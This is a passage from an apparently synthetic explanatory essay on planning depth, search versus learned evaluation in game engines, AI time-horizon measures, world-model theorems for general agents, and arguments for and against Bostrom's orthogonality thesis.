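| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

In the quicker tests Braun used to track training, the engine reached about 2,400 with 64 searches per move. The network is the same in every row, so the whole gain of 1,593 points comes from searching. With the two largest budgets, the engine also explored several lines at the same time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

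Some of the flattening comes from chess itself, because strong players often draw, and no amount of search can win a drawn position against an opponent who makes no mistakes. *The New Chess World Champion* calculates that if a human rated 2,800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest, the engine's rating cannot go above about 3,600, however far ahead it looks.

The quality of the evaluations also limits how much search can achieve. Braun trained a smaller network, with less than a thirteenth as many parameters, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000, so a hundred times more search only made up for its poorer evaluations.

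### Trading search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate at which better estimates can replace search in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. A selection of these snapshots then played on the largest board, using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

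More search made a snapshot stronger, but the gains levelled off at large search budgets. Jones compared snapshots of equal strength and found that ten times as much computation during training replaced about fifteen times as much search during play, down to a minimum of one position per move. For example, an agent that needed to examine 150 positions per move could have played as well by examining about ten if it had been trained with ten times the computation.

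Jones had expected that improving an agent's play would take much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that training could replace search so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search during play has to improve only one move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. But an agent trains only once and has to search again at every move.

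The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that more computation helps an agent by letting it look further ahead. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the same odds arise in a much simpler contest, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. Perhaps a stronger Hex player just picks the best from a larger pool of strategies. Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

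### People learning a new game

People can't reliably report how far ahead they look, and researchers can't set that depth the way Thompson set Belle's. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore inferred it from people's moves. They used a larger variant of noughts and crosses, in which players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible unfinished positions.

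The researchers wrote a program that plays roughly as a person might. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops branches with low scores. It also makes mistakes, because its scores contain random noise and it sometimes overlooks a pattern. For each participant, the researchers adjusted the program's settings until its choices matched that person's as closely as possible. They measured the person's planning depth as the length of the best line in the program's search tree.

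This approach depends on how closely the program resembles people, so the researchers tested the resemblance in several ways. The program predicted about 41 per cent of moves in games they had not used to fit it. Its search trees also helped to predict how long people took to move and which squares they looked at. When 30 observers tried to tell its play from human play, they were right only 55 per cent of the time.

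In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Between the first and last sessions, their ratings rose by 90 points on average and their planning depth grew by about one move. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, meaning that people overlooked fewer patterns. The quality of their evaluations fell very slightly, which lowered ratings by 6.6 points, and about 15 points of the gain remain unexplained. The estimates for planning and attention have margins of error of 11 and 12 points, too wide to show that attention mattered more.

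A second experiment gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned more deeply, as expected if the measure works, but they did not play better. The fitted program estimated that people with 20 seconds also overlooked patterns more often. These lapses, which can include missing a threat already on the board, may have cancelled the benefit of the extra search.

The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Depth and attention improved again. This time people's evaluations improved too, having started out worse than those of the laboratory participants.

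The program's estimates of how far ahead people look are less reliable than its estimates of how that depth changes with experience. It estimates that people look four to six moves ahead, which is more than earlier studies found or players report, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates, but they still rise with experience.

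Good players also seem to know when looking further will help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined over 12 million games. For each position, they compared the moves that Stockfish, a top chess engine, chose after a shallow search and after a deep one. People thought for longer when the deep search found a much better move, and this pattern was more pronounced in stronger players. In many positions the obvious move is also the best one, so searching deeply only uses up time on the clock.

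### Strong play without searching

The most direct challenge to the importance of depth comes from programs that play chess well without building a search tree. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the chance of winning from a position and a legal move. The program plays whichever legal move has the highest predicted chance. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it cannot have just memorised the answers.

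But the predictions it learned to imitate came from Stockfish, which searched for a twentieth of a second on each of 15.3 billion moves, about 8,864 days of computing in total. The self-play networks of Jones and Braun also learned from searches, since each stage of their training used a tree search to improve on the network's own choices. All these networks show that an agent can act on the results of earlier searches without repeating them, but not that it could acquire the same skill if nothing had ever searched.

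Adding search still makes such networks much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a self-taught program from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles.

| Program | Network's suggested move | Best position after one move | 400 searches per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

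The middle column is in effect a search of depth one, and even that added 215 points to AlphaZero's score and 126 to Leela's. On the same scale, Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the network's training data.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was also 2,299, far below its 2,895 against people. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at punishing occasional tactical errors. The gap may also have arisen because people tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and this network was bad at finishing. In an overwhelmingly good position, several moves could get the top score. The network could not remember which winning plan it had begun, so it might switch between plans and let the game move towards a draw. To prevent this, the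 researchers used Stockfish, which does search, whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the player they called searchless had some help from search.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that builds no explicit tree might still look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of this in Leela's move-choosing network, using a method called *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy of it, then transplanted the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the activity for that square had mattered. The important squares included those involved in the immediate move and the one the player would move to on the next turn, after the opponent's reply.

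Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the search for such signals to the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves. The signals grew fainter with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit. They also varied a good deal with the kind of position. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it was comparing them. This ability is much more limited than a search program's. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that the findings so far on Leela and on a network that solves box-pushing puzzles concern particular tasks and a fixed horizon.

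A network can also find the right move and then fail to play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its last layers shifted towards safe, quiet moves, whereas 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

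A very shallow search could have prevented many of these errors. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the same network estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the one it chose. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. A program that looked one ply ahead and recognised checkmate would have found the move.

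Habits like these are sensible in ordinary games, which is presumably why the network learned them. They fail in rare positions where the best move looks reckless until one sees what follows.

### Is the length of a task a measure of planning depth?

Outside games, the best-known measure of how far AI systems can get is the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People first attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the analysts fit a curve that gives the model's probability of success according to the logarithm of the human time:

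P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* log *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

The horizons have grown quickly. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

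The time a task takes a human is different from the number of steps someone must foresee to complete it. Correcting a thousand spelling mistakes may take all day and require no planning, while a chess player may need to see seven moves ahead to find the right one in five minutes. A programmer who runs the code after every change can finish a long project by fixing whatever breaks next. A model's horizon could therefore grow from minutes to days because it makes fewer mistakes or recovers from them better, even if it never looks further ahead than before.

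The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

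The longest horizons are the least certain. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January also had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took eight hours or longer. The November update added longer ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however one treated the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that would affect the doubling time as well.

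Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's newer tasks, models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

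This gap has at least two explanations. An agent that can check its work as it goes has less need to look ahead, so tasks without such checks might expose a lack of planning. But it is also hard to train a model on these tasks by rewarding success, so the models may have learned too little about what good work looks like. We can't distinguish these explanations from the horizon alone, because it measures only the model's results, not how the model reached them.

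An experiment closer to Thompson's would keep the model fixed and vary how long it reasons before answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes this kind of scaling, with accuracy rising by the same amount each time computation doubles. But more computation does not necessarily mean looking further ahead, because a model can use it to make many short attempts and pick the best instead of extending one chain of reasoning.

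### What depth explains and what pattern knowledge explains

Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for half a century. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that chess experts memorize many familiar groups of pieces, along with the moves that usually suit them. Others put more weight on deeper search. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) describe the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to an important debate, but note that the game is relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess or Go, where many useful features are far from obvious.

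Their own results suggest that the two abilities support each other. In a further experiment, better players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, specifically the patterns the fitted program uses to evaluate them. An expert who recognises these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. Fernand Gobet made a similar argument about chess in 1997.

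In machines, pattern knowledge largely determines how much a given amount of search achieves. Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions a second. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed the best human players at the more complex game of Go, examined far fewer because its networks had learned which moves were worth examining. Braun's small network wasted most of a hundredfold increase in search because its estimates were poorer.

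Search matters most where learned patterns mislead, as with the sacrifices that Leela's network rejected. It also matters when an agent has to carry out a plan, which Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes failed to do in winning positions. If an agent's knowledge and goal stay the same, looking further ahead usually makes it more capable, though the gains shrink as the search grows. Search depth predicts capability much less well when two agents differ in what they already know.

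Pattern knowledge, like the estimates of how many clips a stall will yield, is also often tied to one goal. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to predict only the chance of winning, so it would be little use to a player whose only goal was to keep both knights on the board.

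## How accurately must an agent model the world to plan far ahead?

Small prediction errors add up over a long plan. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of going as predicted, the whole plan has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>). Raising that to 90 per cent would require each step to be 99.9 per cent reliable. AI researchers call this problem *compounding error*.

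An agent can limit the damage by checking its progress. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual method in robotics, *model predictive control*. The agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first, observes the result and plans again. Ana does much the same when she finds the ticket machine out of order and thinks of another way to pay. But replanning cannot undo a serious mistake, such as boarding the wrong train.

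Errors can also compound in an agent without a world model. Zhu notes that a system trained to imitate people can make a mistake that puts it in a situation its training data hardly covered, where it is likely to make another.

### What competence at long tasks requires

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without building a model of their own. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve many kinds of long-range goal, its choices must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design.

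The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Actions may have random results, but the probabilities never change. *P* is the probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

A goal in this setting is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, *n*. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by following a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

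The agent may do worse than the best possible agent, and its *failure rate*, δ, limits how much worse. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time.

Now take any agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1. The first theorem states that an observer can use the agent's choices alone to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

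|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | True probability *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

In the first two rows, a tenfold gain in accuracy goes with a roughly hundredfold increase in depth. For agents that rarely fail, the error shrinks faster than this formula implies. In the third row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the tasks are so long that its choices still have to reflect the odds quite accurately. In the last row, the possible error is six times the probability of the event, so an agent can be fully competent at this depth while treating a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible.

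### How the proof questions the agent

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the ticket machine at Ana's station accepts a worn coin 30 per cent of the time and otherwise rejects it. An observer gives an agent the following goal:

- press the red button, then try the coin ten times and have the machine accept it at most *k* times; *or*
- press the green button, then try the coin ten times and have the machine accept it more than *k* times.

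The agent cannot influence the machine, so its best option is to choose the more likely alternative. Its first button press shows which one it has chosen.

The observer repeats the question with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chance of at most two acceptances is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses green up to *k* = 2 and red from *k* = 3. The switch happens at the median number of acceptances, which is three out of ten here, so the observer estimates the probability of acceptance as 0.3. With 100 tries, the switch happens at *k* = 30, and the estimate is accurate to about one part in a hundred. More tries make the goal deeper, so the observer can recover a more accurate model from an agent that is competent at deeper goals.

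A fallible agent gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may already press red at *k* = 2, because red's 38 per cent chance of success is more than 60 per cent of green's 62 per cent chance. It must still press green at *k* = 1 and red at *k* = 3, so the observer can estimate the probability as about 0.2 or 0.3.

This differs from older theorems that attribute beliefs to agents. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to find probabilities and utilities that would make sense of an agent's choices, but those probabilities may be badly wrong. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. The rule that produces the agent's choices contains this information, however that rule works, but they do not show that the agent uses it to plan.

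### One step ahead, and a small experiment

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent can be perfect without any world model, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work. Suppose five buttons are all equally likely to produce a ticket. Pressing any of them is optimal whether the chance is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so an observer cannot infer the chance from the agent's choices.

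Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their questions on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
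| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions halved the error for the best-trained agents but made little difference for the worst-trained, presumably because there was little more to learn from them. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because their average failure rate was low.

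However, all of these agents planned by consulting a world model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can recover a model that is already there. The proof, not the experiment, supports the claim that an agent without a built-in model must acquire one.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The original theorem allows for chance in the environment but assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

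For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and green would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but we could learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. With *P* = 0.5, no failures and a depth of 51, the largest possible error is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

The same guarantee holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the ticket machine as often as it needs to, and may complete the goal without knowing it. The only decision that requires knowledge is which button to press first. Cifuentes points out that the agent might not need the true probabilities if its goals concerned only what it could observe,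 and that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. We therefore learn little from the result about how well an agent must understand a place to navigate it without seeing the full state.

Cifuentes also strengthens the original theorem by using simpler questions. The observer asks the agent to choose between one acceptance and several rejections in a row. With the worn coin, a perfect agent prefers one acceptance (30 per cent) to four rejections in a row (24 per cent), but prefers three rejections in a row (34 per cent) to one acceptance. Those two choices show that the probability of acceptance is between 28 and 32 per cent. The observer can recover the whole model even if the agent is competent only at this much smaller set of goals, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original formula.

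### A narrow goal may need only a poor model

All these results concern agents that can achieve many goals, including pointless ones such as getting a coin rejected seven times out of ten. An agent with one narrow goal may need only a much poorer model. For example, the clip-maximiser in the market could trade perfectly without knowing how many stamps any stall offered.

Zhu points out that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. A simplified description of an agent's situation is *control-sufficient* if an agent using only that description can do as well as one using all its observations. A description sufficient for one goal may be useless for another.

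An agent with a single terminal goal can still have many instrumental ones. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would need a broad model of the world to find ore, generate power, move materials and deal with people who objected, while a machine that only sorts clips on a conveyor belt would not. How much an agent must know therefore depends more on how many different things it has to do to reach its terminal goal than on the goal itself.

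Richens and colleagues note that a broad and accurate model contains enough information to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment. Giving a trained agent a new goal is a further problem, since its habits and estimates may still be suited to the old one.

### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

Looking further ahead made chess programs much stronger, but it does not improve play in every game. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random", an effect researchers call *game-tree pathology*.

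Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found this pathology in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The game starts with a board whose squares are randomly filled with 1s and 0s. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. The obvious evaluation function is the number of 1s remaining.

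Nau calculated how often a program using this function would make the right choice when one option was a certain win and the other a certain loss. With 15 moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8 per cent of the time. Looking 13 moves ahead reduced this to 50.1 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. A search that reached the end of the game would always choose correctly.

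In this game, the evaluation function becomes much more accurate towards the end, so the deeper search had better information, yet it still chose worse moves. Part of the trouble is that a search that picks the highest or lowest of several rough scores tends to pick one that is too high or too low, and it does this at every level of the tree.

Nau suspected that the cause was how the board was filled. Because every square was independent, the strength of one half of the board was unrelated to the strength of the other. Nau designed a second game with the same moves and evaluation function, but filled the board so that closely related positions had similar strengths. With 14 moves left, looking one move ahead gave the right choice 87.7 per cent of the time, and looking 12 moves ahead raised this to 98.1 per cent.

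Chess is probably more like the second game, since a single move seldom turns a strong position into an unrelated one. Pathology is a danger when the search stops before the end of the game, its estimates are imperfect, and neighbouring positions are largely unrelated.

### When the model comes from too little data

Looking too far ahead can also hurt an agent that has learned its world model from limited experience. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that tries each action a few times, estimates the odds of each outcome from the results, and then plans as if those estimates were exact.

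The researchers controlled how far ahead the agent planned by discounting later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the *effective planning horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let *H* be the horizon over which the researchers judge the agent, and *h* the horizon it uses to plan. When the agent knows the rewards but has to learn the odds, its loss compared with perfect planning is, with high probability, at most

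*R*(*H* − *h*) + 2*Rh*² √( ln(2*SAN*/ε) / (2*m*) )

- *R* is the largest reward available in one step.
- *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions.
- *m* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.
- *N* is the number of strategies that could turn out to be the best at horizon *h*, depending on the odds.
- ε is the chance that the bound fails.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls as *h* approaches *H*. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with *h* but falls as the agent gathers data. The bound is therefore often lowest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer as the data increase. The bound is too loose to show exactly how long the horizon should be.

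Planning further ahead is risky because more strategies could be the best one. At a horizon of one step, the best strategy is always to take the largest immediate reward. At very long horizons in a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible strategies could be best, depending on how likely each action is to lead to each state. With that many candidates and little data, one of them may look best by luck, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

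Jiang and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 random worlds of this size and judged them over a horizon of 100 steps. The agents had seen between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The best value of γ averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to planning less than three steps ahead, though it rose with the amount of data. These worlds may exaggerate the effect, because random moves soon scramble the state, so a choice made now has little influence on the distant future.

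The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate model but too many possible futures to search. In a standard test problem called RockSample, a planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

If the model is accurate and the agent can compute its plan exactly, the only reason to shorten the horizon is to save computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, explains that this saving comes at the risk of a worse plan. In *POMRL* (2022), more data, or more weight on correct prior knowledge of how the world behaves, reduced the agent's losses and lengthened its best horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) cites a proof by Grand-Clément and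 Petrik that, even with a perfect model, lengthening the horizon beyond a certain point cannot improve the strategy.

Recent systems that learn their own models show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of one such system on four control tasks, which varied the planning depth but kept the trained model the same. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was between 8.8 and 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual depth of 6, and planning took more than three times as much computation. On the fourth task, Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, performance was still better at 20 steps than at 6.

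How accurately a model predicts the next step does not reliably indicate how well an agent can plan with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one navigation task, and the version that best predicted the next step was the worst for long-range planning. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

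How errors accumulate along the path the agent is considering matters more, and this can vary from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore trained agents to estimate the accumulated error around each state and to plan further ahead where it was small. These agents learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods the researchers compared them with.

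## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what supports it?

An agent with a broad and accurate world model has the information it needs to pursue almost any goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, such an agent could also want almost any goal. In Bostrom's 2012 wording, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom compares an artificial mind with an evolved alien. The alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, and a social one might also care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only terminal goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

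Bostrom's exceptions for very simple systems and for minds that want to be stupid still apply. He adds that a complicated goal may take processing power as well as memory, because an agent arguably has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions.

### Weaker and stronger versions

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, apart from two kinds. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, and he writes that the thesis, taken literally, is false because of such goals. For example, an agent might want to prove a mathematical statement chosen so that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove it, or to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. The second kind would cripple any agent, such as a goal that fills five planets when written down or takes twenty years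 to consult. Armstrong's thesis does not say that an agent could move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another.

In the *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital, an online reference work, Yudkowsky and others distinguish a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. People often confuse both with a third claim, labeled independence in the table.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
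|---|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | For any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent has that goal | A feasible goal that no possible agent could have as its terminal goal |
| Strong orthogonality | Such an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal | Proof that a paperclip maximiser must be less capable than someone paid to make paperclips |
| Independence | An agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its goals | A reliable pattern in the goals of the intelligent agents that actually exist |

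An agent that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even would fail, but this does not count against strong orthogonality, because the goal is impossible for any agent, including one paid to achieve it. Strong orthogonality would be false if a paperclip maximiser could go on wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, and this blind spot impaired its reasoning about other things. It would also be false if agents with strange goals had special trouble keeping those goals or building successors that shared them.

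Armstrong begins by noting that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, which is some evidence that high intelligence does not determine a person's ethics. But a few chosen examples cannot show how strongly intelligence and ethics are related, and people are a small sample of possible minds.

### Hume on belief and desire

A more intelligent agent will usually know more, and that knowledge might change what it wants, though not by itself if David Hume was right about motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and from the arithmetic he learns only how much he owes. Likewise, Ana can work out that the 18:00 train will get her to dinner, but this would not interest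 her if she cared about neither the train nor the dinner.

Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a desire either, since only another impulse could do that. He adds that a desire cannot be true or false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. We may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a mistake. For example, someone who longs for a fruit will stop when they learn that it tastes bad. But Hume thinks a desire that involves no mistake is not contrary to reason, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch their finger.

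According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the Humean theory is still the dominant view. Its modern defenders point out that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires aim to make the world fit them. If it starts to rain, Ana should give up her belief that it is dry, but she can go on wanting it to be dry. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon hold that believing one ought to keep a promise can be enough to move a person to keep it. Humeans reply that two people may both believe giving to famine relief is a duty, but only one writes a cheque. Their opponents answer that the other may have a stronger competing motive. The encyclopedia leaves the dispute unresolved.

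Even if Hume is right, his theory removes only one obstacle to the orthogonality thesis. Some goals might be incompatible with great skill at planning even if beliefs never produce goals. The theory also treats beliefs and desires as separate states, but Jessica Taylor denies that they are separate in agents with limited computing power.

Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

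1. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs made it want.
2. An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. An agent might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, and yet its builders could make it pursue any goal they liked.

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) examines each of these. It suggests that staunch believers in moral facts will reject the first, because they are likely to think that moral beliefs override everything else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping what morality requires would produce an overriding motive to do it.

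The second is harder to dismiss, since an agent can be very good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. But Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent competent at many long tasks must have an accurate model of how its surroundings behave, so it can do without only the true beliefs that make no difference to its plans.

Bostrom's third way of defending the thesis gives it little independent support. It works only if builders could give the alien system any goal, which is the claim in dispute.

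### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong sets aside the debate about moral truth and asks which goals a machine could have. He begins with agents that could exist in theory:

1. One can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, by rewarding an agent when the world is as the goal requires.
2. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, pursues any reward signal about as well as any agent could.
3. So for any measurable goal *G*, there is a theoretical agent of very high intelligence that pursues *G*.
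4. An agent like AIXI with goal *G* could design a machine that would fit in our world and pursue *G* as effectively as possible.
5. So a highly intelligent agent with goal *G* could exist in our world.

AIXI is built with a separate place for its goal, so the first three lines show nothing about minds built in other ways. The second line is also too strong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI can misbehave drastically if its initial probabilities come from a badly chosen reference machine. When its intelligence is measured using some other reference machines, it scores close to the lowest possible value. Armstrong can accept this if at least one reference machine makes AIXI capable in our world for every goal. That claim is weaker than saying AIXI is the best possible agent.

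AIXI's possible goals are also limited. Yudkowsky notes that its computable variant, AIXItl, can only have goals about its sensory inputs, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of making huge diamonds exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes beyond reward signals and proves that a best policy exists for a version of AIXI with any continuous utility function, roughly one that gives similar values to histories that agree for a long time. But these histories contain only the agent's own actions and observations, so the utility function would give a perfect fake diamond the same value as a real one.

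Line 5 does not follow from line 4. The designer would produce the best possible machine for pursuing *G*, but that machine might still be poor at pursuing it. If giving a limited agent goal *G* always damaged its planning, even an infinitely clever designer could not prevent the damage.

Armstrong replies that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal *G* that no efficient real-world agent could have. They must also believe that a human society would fail to build such an agent even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong grants that these consequences all follow from the first claim, so they show how bold the denial is without adding evidence against it.

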